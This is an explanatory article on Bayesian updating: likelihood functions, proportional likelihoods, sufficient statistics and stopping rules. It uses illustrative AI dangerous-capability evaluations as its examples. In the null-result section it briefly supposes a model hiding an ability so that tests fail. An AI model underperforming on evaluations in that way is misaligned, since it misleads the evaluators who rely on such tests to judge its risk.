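# When Different Observations Justify the Same Bayesian Update

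## Hypotheses, likelihoods and Bayes' theorem

Bayesian inference is a way of revising beliefs in response to evidence. A person assigns a probability to each possibility under consideration, makes an observation, and adjusts the probabilities by Bayes' theorem. The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject was published in 1764, after his death. Two people who start with the same probabilities and observe different things will usually end up with different beliefs, but some observations that look quite different call for exactly the same adjustment. A precise condition determines when this happens.

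Two evaluators want to find out whether an AI model can break into a small computer network they have set up. The first gives the model ten attempts, and it succeeds twice. The second gives it four attempts, and it succeeds once. (The case and its numbers, here and in later calculations, are illustrative.) The observed success rates, 20% and 25%, are close, but the first evaluator has seen more than twice as many attempts. Suppose the two held the same opinion of the model beforehand. They must still hold the same opinion now if their results have proportional likelihood functions, a condition that takes some groundwork to explain.

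### What the evaluators are measuring

Both are running a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as aiding a cyber attack. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, separated these tests from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model has a propensity to use its capabilities for harm. Its list of dangerous capabilities included cyber-offence, deception and help with acquiring weapons. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. The harm that actually follows also depends on where the model runs, what its user intends and which filters screen its output.

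The simplest way to measure what a model can do is its success rate per attempt, meaning the probability that it succeeds on a single try at a particular task. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to a failure on one try and a success on the next. The rate applies to the model together with its set-up, and may change with the tools, the instructions, the time limit or the elicitation, which is the effort testers put into bringing out the model's abilities. This is one reason why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that evaluators report the system version, the environment and the elicitation procedure along with the result.

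We observe only the frequency of successes, not the underlying rate. Two successes in ten attempts could come from a rate of 20%, from 8% with some luck, or from 50% with bad luck. A low rate also doesn't mean that the model is harmless. At 2% per attempt, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Hypotheses and priors

To reason about the unknown rate, the evaluators first need a hypothesis space, the full set of possibilities among which they divide their probability. A serious analysis would include every rate from 0% to 100%, but three are enough to show how the method works: 2%, 20% and 50%.

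Each of these is a simple hypothesis, because it fixes the probability of every possible test outcome. A composite hypothesis groups several simple ones. If the evaluators regard any rate of 20% or more as dangerous, then "the model is dangerous" is composite, with the 20% and 50% rates as its members. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, make the same distinction using sets, with simple hypotheses as elements of the hypothesis space and composite ones as subsets of it.

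The prior is the probability that an evaluator gives each hypothesis before the test, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Suppose both evaluators assign prior probabilities of 70% to the 2% rate, 20% to the 20% rate and 10% to the 50% rate. Bayesians have long disagreed about where such numbers should come from. Some treat them as personal degrees of belief, and others want to base them on an assessment of how plausible each hypothesis is given everything known before the test. The mathematics is the same either way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes.

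The choice of hypothesis space matters more. A possibility that is missing from the list has a probability of zero, and no observation can raise it. If the true rate is 8%, neither evaluator can discover that with these three hypotheses, however many attempts she runs. Whether two observations are equivalent also depends on the list, and observations that are equivalent under one list may not be under a longer one.

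### Experiments and likelihood functions

An experiment, as Mayo-Wilson and Saraf define it, consists of a set of possible outcomes plus a probability for each outcome under each hypothesis. The second evaluator's experiment has five possible outcomes, from no successes to four. Assume that the attempts are independent and that the rate *p* stays the same throughout. One success followed by three failures then has probability *p*(1 − *p*)³. Since the success could have come on any of the four attempts, exactly one success has probability 4*p*(1 − *p*)³. The same reasoning fills in the rest of the experiment:

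| Success rate per attempt | 0 successes | 1 success | 2 successes | 3 successes | 4 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9224 | 0.0753 | 0.0023 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 20% | 0.4096 | 0.4096 | 0.1536 | 0.0256 | 0.0016 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 0.2500 | 0.3750 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 |

(The two zeros in the first row are very small numbers after rounding.)

Mixing up the rows and columns of this table causes a good deal of confusion. Each row is an ordinary probability distribution over the outcomes under one hypothesis, and it adds up to one because the test must have some outcome. Each column is a likelihood function, which gives the probability of what the evaluator observed as a function of the hypothesis. The second evaluator saw one success, so her likelihood function is 0.0753, 0.4096, 0.2500, which adds up to about 0.73. If she had seen no successes, the total would have been about 1.39.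 The entries in a column come from three different distributions, so they don't have to add up to any particular number.

A likelihood is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, although "likelihood" and "probability" mean much the same in everyday English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the terminology unfortunate and illustrates the difference with American mortality figures for the year 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, and this is the likelihood of the hypothesis "this person died" on the observation that the person was 75 or older. The posterior probability of that hypothesis on the same observation is only about 8%, the share of people aged 75 or older who died. Mistaking the likelihood for the posterior would overstate an old person's risk of death about sevenfold.

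The likelihoods also depend on assumptions about how the test works. The calculation above assumed that the attempts were independent. If the model could keep notes and use them in later attempts, its chance of success would rise from one attempt to the next, and the table would be wrong even if the evaluator had counted the successes correctly.

### Bayes' theorem

In its ordinary form the theorem gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis *H* after an observation *E*:

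$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior and $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood. The denominator $P(E)$ is the overall probability of the observation, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses. Dividing by $P(E)$ makes the posteriors add up to one, whatever the likelihoods add up to.

The first evaluator saw two successes in ten attempts. There are 45 ways to place them, so her likelihood at rate *p* is 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸. That comes to 0.0153 for the 2% rate, 0.3020 for the 20% rate and 0.0439 for the 50% rate. Multiplying by the priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.0107, 0.0604 and 0.0044, which add up to 0.0755. Dividing each product by this total gives posteriors of 14% for the 2% rate, 80% for the 20% rate and 6% for the 50% rate.

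Applying the same steps to the second evaluator's column of the table gives 33%, 51% and 16%. The two evaluators therefore disagree, although they shared a prior and saw similar frequencies. Four attempts distinguish the hypotheses less sharply than ten, so the second evaluator still gives appreciable probability to both outer hypotheses, while the first gives them little.

The observation entered these calculations only through the likelihood. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that this is true in general: the posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood. So if two different results have the same effect on everyone, the explanation must lie in their likelihood functions.

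### The odds form

It is often easier to compare two hypotheses with each other than to compute every posterior. The odds of one hypothesis against another are its probability divided by the other's. Writing the theorem once for $H_1$ and once for $H_2$ and dividing makes the awkward term $P(E)$ cancel:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

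The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The first evaluator's likelihood ratio for the 20% rate against the 2% rate is 0.3020/0.0153, or about 20, which takes her prior odds of 2 to 7 to posterior odds of about 5.6 to 1. The second evaluator's ratio is only about 5.4, which takes the same prior odds to roughly 1.6 to 1.

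In this form, the evaluators can disagree about the prior odds and still agree on the likelihood ratio. Someone far more suspicious of the model would start and finish with different odds, but two successes in ten would still multiply her odds between these two rates by 20. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf stress that the equation holds for any prior. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests, where the number of prompts and the rate of harm per prompt determine the ratio.

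The same method works for more than two hypotheses. The tutorial *Bayes’ rule, odds form* describes a murder with three suspects, Green, White and Mustard, whose prior odds are 20 to 2 to 1. If guilty, they would have used a wrench with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 30%, respectively. Once the weapon is found to be a wrench, multiplying each suspect's odds by the matching likelihood gives 40 to 6 to 1. White is still well behind Green, despite being the most likely to use a wrench.

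The likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses doesn't depend on anyone's prior, but a ratio that involves a composite hypothesis generally does. The likelihood of "the model is dangerous" is an average of the likelihoods of the success rates it includes, weighted by their relative prior probabilities. The first evaluator thinks the 20% rate twice as probable as the 50% rate, so her average is 0.216. Her likelihood ratio for "dangerous" against the 2% rate is about 14, which raises her probability for "dangerous" from 30% to 86%. Suppose a colleague also starts at 30% but thinks the 50% rate twice as probable as the 20% rate. His average is 0.130 and his ratio about 8.5, so the same two successes in ten raise his probability only to 78%.

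### Reading a null result

A null result is an evaluation in which the model did not show the capability being tested. If the second evaluator had seen four failures, her probability that the model is dangerous would have fallen from 30% to 12%, by the first column of the table. That is a real change, but it is far from showing that the model is safe, because a model with a 20% success rate fails all four attempts in about 41% of such tests. How much a null result should change anyone's probability depends on how often a capable model would produce it.

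The table makes that frequency easy to find, but it assumes that the model does in the test whatever it is able to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). Evaluators observe performance but mostly want to know about competence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. If a model is hiding an ability, or the test set-up is too weak to bring it out, four failures may be nearly as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so the evaluator should stay close to her prior.

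## Proportional likelihoods give the same posterior under every prior

The two evaluators reached different posteriors because two successes in ten attempts and one success in four have likelihood functions of different shapes. Dividing the first evaluator's likelihoods by the second's gives about 0.20 at the 2% rate, 0.74 at the 20% rate and 0.18 at the 50% rate. The evaluators would have agreed under every shared prior if and only if those three quotients had been equal.

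### The theorem and its proof

Let *E* be an outcome of one experiment and *F* an outcome of another (or of the same one), and let *θ* stand for any simple hypothesis in a finite hypothesis space. Their likelihood functions are proportional if there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that

$$P(E \mid \theta) = c\,P(F \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The constant of proportionality can be any positive number, but it must be the same for every hypothesis. Two observations *E* and *F* are posterior equivalent if they lead to the same posterior under every prior. To cover observations that someone thought impossible, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf also require that any prior that yields a posterior after *E* yields one after *F*, and vice versa. According to the theorem, two observations are posterior equivalent exactly when their likelihood functions are proportional.

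One direction is a single line of algebra. After *E*, the posterior of any hypothesis *H*, simple or composite, is the sum of likelihood times prior over the members of *H*, divided by the same sum over the whole hypothesis space. Substituting $c\,P(F \mid \theta)$ for $P(E \mid \theta)$ gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{\sum_{\theta \in H} c\,P(F \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\text{all } \theta} c\,P(F \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = P(H \mid F).$$

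The constant multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels. The calculation uses no particular property of the prior, so the result holds for every prior.

An urn example from Mayo-Wilson and Saraf helps to explain why the constant does not affect the posterior. An urn of the first type has 15 blue and 30 white balls among its 100, and an urn of the second type has 10 blue and 20 white. Blue is half as probable as white in both, so drawing a blue ball is as probable as drawing a white one and then winning a fair coin toss, whichever type the urn is. The toss is independent of the urn's type, so someone trying to work out the type should update on blue just as she would on white.

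For the other direction, suppose that *E* and *F* give matching posteriors under every prior. Pick a hypothesis $\theta_0$ under which *F* is possible, and imagine someone who is certain of it. She can update on *F*, so by the extra clause she can also update on *E*, which means that *E* is possible under $\theta_0$ too. Let *c* be $P(E \mid \theta_0)/P(F \mid \theta_0)$. Now take any other hypothesis *θ* and a prior that spreads its probability over *θ* and $\theta_0$. The posterior odds between them are the same after *E* as after *F*, and so are the prior odds, so by the odds form of Bayes' theorem the likelihood ratios must match too:

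$$\frac{P(E \mid \theta)}{P(E \mid \theta_0)} = \frac{P(F \mid \theta)}{P(F \mid \theta_0)}.$$

Rearranging gives $P(E \mid \theta) = c\,P(F \mid \theta)$. Since *θ* could have been any hypothesis, the same *c* works for all of them.

If *E* and *F* are both impossible under every hypothesis, their likelihoods are trivially proportional, and nobody will ever have to update on either. Otherwise, proportional likelihoods must be zero under the same hypotheses, because a positive constant times zero is still zero. The equivalence therefore fails if *E* is possible and *F* impossible under even one hypothesis.

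This is easy to overlook when the likelihood functions look alike. In an example that Mayo-Wilson and Saraf take from the statistical literature, the hypotheses and the possible observations are both the positive whole numbers. Under hypothesis *θ*, the observation is equally likely to be 2*θ*, 2*θ* + 1, or half of *θ* rounded down (or 1 if *θ* is 1). Every observation's likelihood function equals one third at three hypotheses and zero everywhere else. Yet no two observations are equivalent, because if *n* is larger than *m*, hypothesis 2*n* gives *n* a probability of one third and *m* a probability of zero.

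"Every prior" also carries an unstated assumption that people agree on the likelihoods. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, a manuscript closely related to Mayo-Wilson and Saraf's paper, makes this assumption explicit by considering only people whose conditional beliefs match the stated likelihoods. It distinguishes statistical hypotheses, such as "the coin lands heads half the time and the tosses are independent", from scientific ones, such as "the coin is evenly weighted". A scientific hypothesis gives probabilities to outcomes only when combined with background assumptions, for instance about who is tossing the coin. "The model can break into small networks" is a scientific hypothesis. Two people who make different background assumptions about it have different likelihood functions, so one may be right to treat two results as equivalent while the other is right not to.

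### Stronger, weaker and incomparable results

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf illustrate proportionality with two hypotheses and two experiments. *A* and *B* are outcomes of the first experiment, and *A′* and *B′* are outcomes of the second:

| | *A* | *B* | *A′* | *B′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under θ₁ | 0.423 | 0.564 | 0.846 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood under θ₂ | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio, θ₁ to θ₂ | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 12 |

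The likelihoods of *A* are three quarters of those of *B* and half of those of *A′*, so all three observations give the same posterior under any given prior. Someone who starts at 50% for θ₁ ends at 91.6% after any of them, and someone who starts at 10% ends at 54.7%. The calculation doesn't depend on what else could have happened in the second experiment, so the table omits its remaining outcomes.

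*B′* is less probable than *A* under both hypotheses, but it supports θ₁ more strongly, raising the same two people's probabilities of θ₁ to 92.3% and 57.1%. A likelihood function affects the posterior only through its shape, not its height.

The paper states three general claims. Claim 3 adds a third equivalent condition to the theorem above, that *E* and *F* support every hypothesis over every rival to the same degree. The paper phrases the claim's first condition in terms of the likelihood principle, the disputed thesis that observations with proportional likelihoods are equivalent as evidence, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that thesis. Claims 1 and 2 deal with observations that are not equivalent.

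Claim 1 says when *E* supports a hypothesis *H*₁ over a rival *H*₂ at least as strongly as *F* does, under every prior. Both hypotheses may be composite. *E* must be possible wherever *F* is, and every member θ₁ of *H*₁ and θ₂ of *H*₂ must satisfy

$$P(E \mid \theta_1)\,P(F \mid \theta_2) \ge P(E \mid \theta_2)\,P(F \mid \theta_1).$$

This is a comparison of likelihood ratios, multiplied out so that nobody has to divide by zero.

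Bayesians can disagree about whether two successes in ten support "the model is dangerous" over the 2% rate more strongly than one success in four does, because "dangerous" covers both a 20% and a 50% success rate. For the 20% rate against the 2% rate, the likelihood ratio is about 20 for two successes in ten and 5.4 for one in four. For the 50% rate against the 2% rate, the order reverses, with ratios of 2.9 and 3.3. The answer therefore depends on how a person divides her probability for "dangerous" between the two rates. For most people, two successes in ten is the stronger result. One success in four is stronger only for someone who puts about 97% or more of that probability on the 50% rate.

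Claim 2 covers the simpler question of whether an observation favours *H*₁ over *H*₂ at all. An observation does so under every prior if it is possible under every member of both hypotheses and every member of *H*₁ makes it at least as probable as every member of *H*₂ does. Both evaluators' results meet this condition, since each is more probable under either dangerous rate than under the 2% rate. Everyone who accepts the likelihoods must therefore agree that each result is evidence of danger, though they can disagree about which is stronger.

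### How much agreement is enough

Checking every prior sounds like endless work, but with discrete hypotheses one prior will do, provided that it excludes nothing. Suppose someone gives every simple hypothesis a positive probability and finds that *E* and *F* lead to the same complete posterior. Then for every *θ*

$$\frac{P(E \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(F \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(F)}.$$

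Since the prior $P(\theta)$ is never zero, it cancels, leaving $P(E \mid \theta) = c\,P(F \mid \theta)$ with $c = P(E)/P(F)$. So if one person whose prior rules out no hypothesis would reach the same posterior from either observation, so would everyone else who shares her likelihoods. The prior must rule out nothing because wherever it is zero, both posteriors are zero regardless of the likelihoods.

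The agreement also has to cover the complete posterior. For example, a model might be harmless, moderately capable or highly capable, with "dangerous" covering the last two. One observation has likelihoods of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 under these hypotheses. Another has a likelihood of 0.5 under all three, so it leaves every prior over them unchanged.

Under equal priors, both observations put the probability of "dangerous" at two thirds, because the likelihoods 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5. The full posteriors differ, however, at 33%, 13% and 53% after the first observation and 33% each after the second. If the priors are instead 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the prior probability of "dangerous" is still two thirds, but the first observation lowers it to 58.3% while the second leaves it at 66.7%. The original agreement therefore depended on the choice of prior. If two teams report the same probability of danger,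 that does not show that their test results are equivalent.

Agreement about a single composite hypothesis is informative only if it holds under every prior. Applying Claim 1 in both directions to "dangerous" and "not dangerous" shows that the quotient of the two results' likelihoods is the same for every hypothesis on one side as for every hypothesis on the other. All the quotients are then equal, provided the observations are possible under at least one hypothesis on each side. So if two results give the same probability of danger under every prior, they are equivalent for every other question about the hypotheses.

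### Sufficient statistics

A full record and a good summary of it are the most familiar example of equivalent observations. The first evaluator's log might record that the model succeeded on its third and seventh attempts and failed on the other eight. At success rate *p*, that sequence has probability *p*²(1 − *p*)⁸. She reports only "two successes in ten", which has probability 45*p*²(1 − *p*)⁸. The two likelihood functions differ by a factor of 45 at every rate, so readers of the log and of the report should draw the same conclusions about *p*.

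A summary with this property is a sufficient statistic. The lecture notes *Principles for Statistical Inference* explain it by splitting the probability of the full data into two factors:

$$P(\text{data} \mid \theta) = P(\text{data} \mid \text{summary}) \times P(\text{summary} \mid \theta).$$

The first factor doesn't involve the hypothesis, so it serves as the constant *c*. It equals 1/45 here because, given two successes, all 45 orders are equally probable whatever the success rate. The count would not be sufficient if the model could learn between attempts, because late successes would then be more probable than early ones under some hypotheses.

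Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, illustrate the grouping with a small model. An experiment has four outcomes, with probabilities *θ*/3, 2*θ*/3, (1 − *θ*)/3 and 2(1 − *θ*)/3. Whatever the value of *θ*, the second outcome is twice as probable as the first, and the fourth is twice as probable as the third. A statistician interested in *θ* therefore need only record whether the outcome was one of the first two or one of the last two, because which member of the pair occurred gives no further information about *θ*.

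In a finite experiment, grouping all outcomes whose likelihood functions are proportional gives the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary that preserves every posterior. The second evaluator's count of successes can't be compressed further, since no two columns of her table are proportional. If she reported only "at least one success", she would merge results that lead to different posteriors.

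*Statistical reduction before the target is known* (de Heide, 2026) considers how far data can be compressed before anyone knows which decision they will be used for. De Heide judges a summary by the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve with the information available. In a finite experiment, a summary leaves the Bayes risk unchanged for every possible later decision exactly when it is sufficient. Discarding more may be harmless for some decisions, but it will always raise the Bayes risk for at least one. As with posteriors, it is enough to check one prior that excludes nothing, because de Heide can turn any change of prior into a change in the losses.

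Textbooks often apply the grouping rule to continuous measurements, but Cavalcante and Patriota show that it can fail there, because changing a probability density at a single point changes no probabilities. They take a sample of two or more normally distributed measurements with an unknown mean, for which the sum of the measurements is sufficient. For each value of the mean, they set the density to zero at one point, chosen so that every possible sample is such a point for some value of the mean. The experiment is unchanged, but no two samples now have proportional densities, so the rule would wrongly imply that the only lossless summary is the data itself. Their repair, for a summary already known to be sufficient, compares densities across a countable set of hypotheses instead of the full continuum. The simple rule still works for records of capability tests, because they consist of counts,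 logs and grades, which are discrete.

### Adding hypotheses

Removing a hypothesis keeps proportional likelihoods proportional, but adding one may not, because the ratio of the two likelihoods at the new hypothesis may differ from their ratio at the others.

With only two hypotheses, equivalence is cheap, since a single likelihood ratio has to match. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's success rate is either 20% or 80%. Each success multiplies the odds on 80% by four and each failure divides them by four, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. One success in one attempt is then equivalent to two successes in three. Adding a 50% rate changes that:

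| Success rate | 1 success in 1 | 2 successes in 3 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.096 | 2.08 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.384 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.375 | 1.33 |

Under equal priors on all three rates, the 80% rate has a posterior of 53% after the single success and 45% after two successes in three attempts. The difference can be much larger in longer runs. If 20% and 80% are the only candidates, 51 successes in 101 attempts are also equivalent to one success in one, and leave the evaluator leaning towards 80%. But that record is about three billion times as probable under a 50% rate as under an 80% rate. An evaluator who had left 50% off the list would treat overwhelming evidence for it as mild evidence for 80%.

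If the list contains every rate between 0% and 100%, two results are equivalent only when they have the same number of successes and the same number of failures. The ratio of two such likelihood functions is a constant times a power of *p* times a power of 1 − *p*, and it is the same for all values of *p* only if both exponents are zero. Tests with different stopping rules can still produce equivalent results, since they can end with the same counts. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* makes the similar point that, when coloured balls are drawn from an urn of unknown composition, no sample is equivalent to a larger one.

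Some hypotheses can be added to the list without destroying any equivalence. Suppose that under one hypothesis the model tries on every attempt and succeeds on 20% of them. Under a second, it tries on only half of its attempts, at random, and succeeds on 40% of those. If the evaluator's record doesn't distinguish a failed try from no try, both hypotheses give every possible record the same probability. Adding the second to a list that contains the first therefore only repeats an existing quotient.

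It does create another difficulty, which people sometimes confuse with equivalent observations. In a table of likelihoods, two observations are equivalent if their columns are proportional, while two hypotheses are inseparable if their rows are identical. The likelihood ratio between inseparable hypotheses is one for every outcome, so repeating the test ten thousand times would leave the prior odds between them unchanged. To tell them apart, someone would need to run a different experiment that records whether the model tried.

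Unknown features of the test also belong in the hypothesis space. If an automatic grader passes an unknown fraction of failed attempts by mistake, its error rate is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the result but isn't the quantity asked about. Each simple hypothesis then has to specify both a success rate and an error rate. Suppose two evaluators use different graders, each with its own unknown error rate. The first grader's error rate affects the probability of the first evaluator's result but not the second's, so their likelihood functions can't be proportional over the combined hypothesis space. Their posteriors for the success rate alone may still agree under particular priors, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* identifies comparisons between experiments with different nuisance parameters as needing more research.

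### Nearly proportional likelihoods

Exact proportionality is a strict condition, and results that come close to it should lead to posteriors that are close. To see how close, suppose that the quotient $P(E \mid \theta)/P(F \mid \theta)$ lies between two positive numbers *a* and *b* for every hypothesis. For any *H* and any rival *K*, the posterior odds after *E* satisfy

$$\frac{\sum_{\theta \in H} P(E \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta \in K} P(E \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} \le \frac{b\,\sum_{\theta \in H} P(F \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{a\,\sum_{\theta \in K} P(F \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}.$$

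The right-hand side is *b*/*a* times the posterior odds after *F*. Swapping *a* and *b* gives a lower bound. The two sets of posterior odds therefore differ by at most a factor of *b*/*a*, whatever the prior. If *a* equals *b*, this factor is one and the odds are equal, as the theorem states.

The original evaluators' quotients ranged from 0.18 to 0.74, so their posterior odds can differ by at most a factor of about 4.2. The odds differ by that much between the two extreme hypotheses, the 20% and 50% rates, where the first evaluator's odds are 13.7 to 1 and the second's are 3.3 to 1. For "dangerous" against "not dangerous", their odds are about 6 to 1 and 2 to 1, well within the bound.

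A factor of 4.2 allows the posterior probabilities to differ by up to 34 percentage points. A factor of 1.1 allows a difference of at most 2.4 points, which would change few decisions. No bound exists if one observation is impossible under a hypothesis that permits the other.

When *a* and *b* are chosen as tightly as possible, the logarithm of *b*/*a* is called the Hilbert metric. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, show that it is zero exactly when two functions are proportional, and derive a sharp limit on how far apart two probability distributions at a given Hilbert distance can be. A quick way to test whether two observations are equivalent is to check whether their log-likelihoods differ by the same amount at every hypothesis. *Measure flow path recovery in Bayes Hilbert spaces* (2026) uses a geometry built on this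 idea, in which functions that differ only by a positive constant factor are the same point.

*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) notes that multiplying two densities by the same positive function leaves the Hilbert distance between them unchanged. If that function is a prior that excludes nothing, the distance between two posteriors therefore equals the distance between the likelihood functions that produced them.

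The function could also be the likelihood of some further result that both evaluators see. If they watched another hundred attempts together, their odds between the 20% and 50% rates would still differ by a factor of 4.2. In practice they would probably stop caring, because once the odds reach a million to one, a factor of four barely changes the probability. Shared evidence brings people's probabilities together by making some hypotheses overwhelmingly more probable than others, without changing the ratio between their odds.

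### When equal posteriors mean equal decisions

Suppose a company will withhold a model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 75%. After two successes in ten, that probability is 86%, so the company withholds the model. After one success in four, the probability is 67%, so the company releases the model. With a threshold of 50%, the company would withhold the model in both cases, so different posteriors don't always lead to different decisions.

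Equal posteriors lead to the same decision if the value of each option depends only on which hypothesis is true. The expected value of an option is then the average of its values under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. Equivalent observations give the same weights, so the ranking of the options is the same.

Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, points out that the value of an option can also depend on which experiment someone ran. In his example, a regulator receives identical data on a drug from one of two scientists. One would have stopped her trial as soon as the results looked good enough, and the other fixed the number of patients in advance. The regulator should have the same beliefs about the drug in either case. But other scientists are watching what he approves, and if he rewards a trial design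 that he dislikes, he will encourage them to use it.

In the version that Gandenberger analyses mathematically, the regulator announces in advance how large a likelihood ratio he will demand from each design, and the scientist then picks the design that gives her the best chance of approval. A regulator who maximises expected utility can always demand a larger ratio from the trial that stops on reaching a target, and under some conditions he must. He reads the data the same way under either design, but he also takes into account the consequences that approval has beyond the drug.

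The value of an option can also depend on facts that the hypotheses leave out. The log and the count of the model's ten attempts are equivalent for anyone estimating its success rate. But if the log also shows that both successes relied on the same unchanged default password, the engineer who maintains the test network has good reason to prefer the log.

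## Stopping rules and why they usually drop out of the posterior

In another example, an evaluator decides beforehand to give the model twelve attempts, and it succeeds three times. Her colleague decides to continue until the model has succeeded three times, which happens on the twelfth attempt. Both end with three successes and nine failures. They differ only in their stopping rule, the rule that decides when data collection ends. A given prior should lead to the same posterior after either result, but the usual significance test gives the two evaluators different answers.

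### Three successes in twelve attempts

With the number of attempts fixed at twelve, there are 220 ways to place three successes, so the result has probability 220*θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹ at success rate *θ*. The colleague's last attempt has to be a success, because that is what ended her test. Only the other two successes can move, among the first eleven attempts, which leaves 55 arrangements and a probability of 55*θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹. Everything that depends on the rate is in the shared term *θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹, so the first likelihood is four times the second at every rate:

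| Success rate per attempt | Twelve attempts fixed | Until the third success | Quotient (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00147 | 0.00037 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.2362 | 0.0591 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.0537 | 0.0134 | 4 |

With the earlier priors of 70%, 20% and 10%, either result gives posteriors of 2%, 88% and 10%.

Suppose the evaluators want to test the hypothesis that the rate is 50% against the alternative of a lower rate. A p-value is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For the first evaluator, such a result is three or fewer successes in twelve attempts, which has probability 299/4096, or .073. For her colleague, it is needing twelve or more attempts to get three successes. This happens when the first eleven attempts contain at most two successes, which has probability 67/2048, or .033. At the conventional threshold of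 .05, only the colleague can reject the 50% rate.

The p-values differ because they include different outcomes that neither evaluator saw. The first includes zero, one or two successes in twelve attempts, and the second includes tests that would have run to thirteen attempts or more. Bayes' theorem uses only the column of the table for the outcome that occurred.

### Separating the data from the decision to stop

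The cancellation doesn't depend on these two particular rules. Let $s_j$ be the probability that an evaluator stops after attempt *j*, given the results up to that point. If the attempts are independent, the probability of a log that ends at attempt *n* is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n,\ \text{stop at } n \mid \theta) = \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \theta)}_{\text{data}} \times \underbrace{s_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1 - s_j)}_{\text{stopping}}.$$

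*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) uses a factorisation of this kind to show that the stopping part is usually irrelevant. It can depend on the results in any way, and as long as it doesn't also depend on *θ*, it is another constant that cancels in Bayes' theorem.

The stopping part is exactly one for both evaluators, because after each attempt the results so far determine whether the test continues. If their logs match attempt for attempt, the logs have the same probability, *θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹. The 220 and the 55 only count how many different logs each evaluator would summarise in the same way. A third evaluator might have a 5% chance of being called away after each attempt. Her stopping part would be 0.95¹¹ × 0.05, or about 0.028, whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

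A stopping rule is noninformative if the decision to stop depends on the hypothesis only through the recorded data. Berger and Wolpert credit the term to Raiffa and Schlaifer. The definition covers an experimenter who stops because she runs out of money, has a dinner date, or likes her results.

The name "noninformative" is a little misleading, since the length of a test can be very informative. If the colleague had needed 150 attempts to get three successes, she would have had good evidence of a low rate. But her log would already contain the 147 failures, so the decision to stop would add no further evidence. According to Berger and Wolpert, much of the disagreement about how often informative rules occur comes from confusing the information in the length of a test with the information in the decision to stop.

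A stopping rule is informative when the decision to stop provides evidence about the hypothesis that isn't in the log. Suppose, for example, that a manager has read another team's confidential report on the model and decides after the twelfth attempt whether to end the test. He is more likely to end it if the model is more capable, with probability 10% if its rate is 2%, 30% if its rate is 20%, and 90% if its rate is 50%. When he does end it, the likelihood function is *θ*³(1 − *θ*)⁹ multiplied by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9, respectively. The posteriors are then 1%, 74% and 25%, whereas an evaluator who ignored his decision would wrongly calculate 2%, 88% and 10%.

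Berger and Wolpert give a more extreme example. A success rate is either 49% or 51%, and trials arrive at random, about once a second if the rate is 49% and once an hour if it is 51%. The experiment ends with the first trial to arrive after one minute. Suppose 60 trials have taken place. Even 60 straight successes would favour the 51% rate by a factor of only 11. But if the rate were 51%, the first trial would almost certainly have arrived after the minute was up and ended the experiment, so the number of trials is almost conclusive evidence that the rate is 49%.

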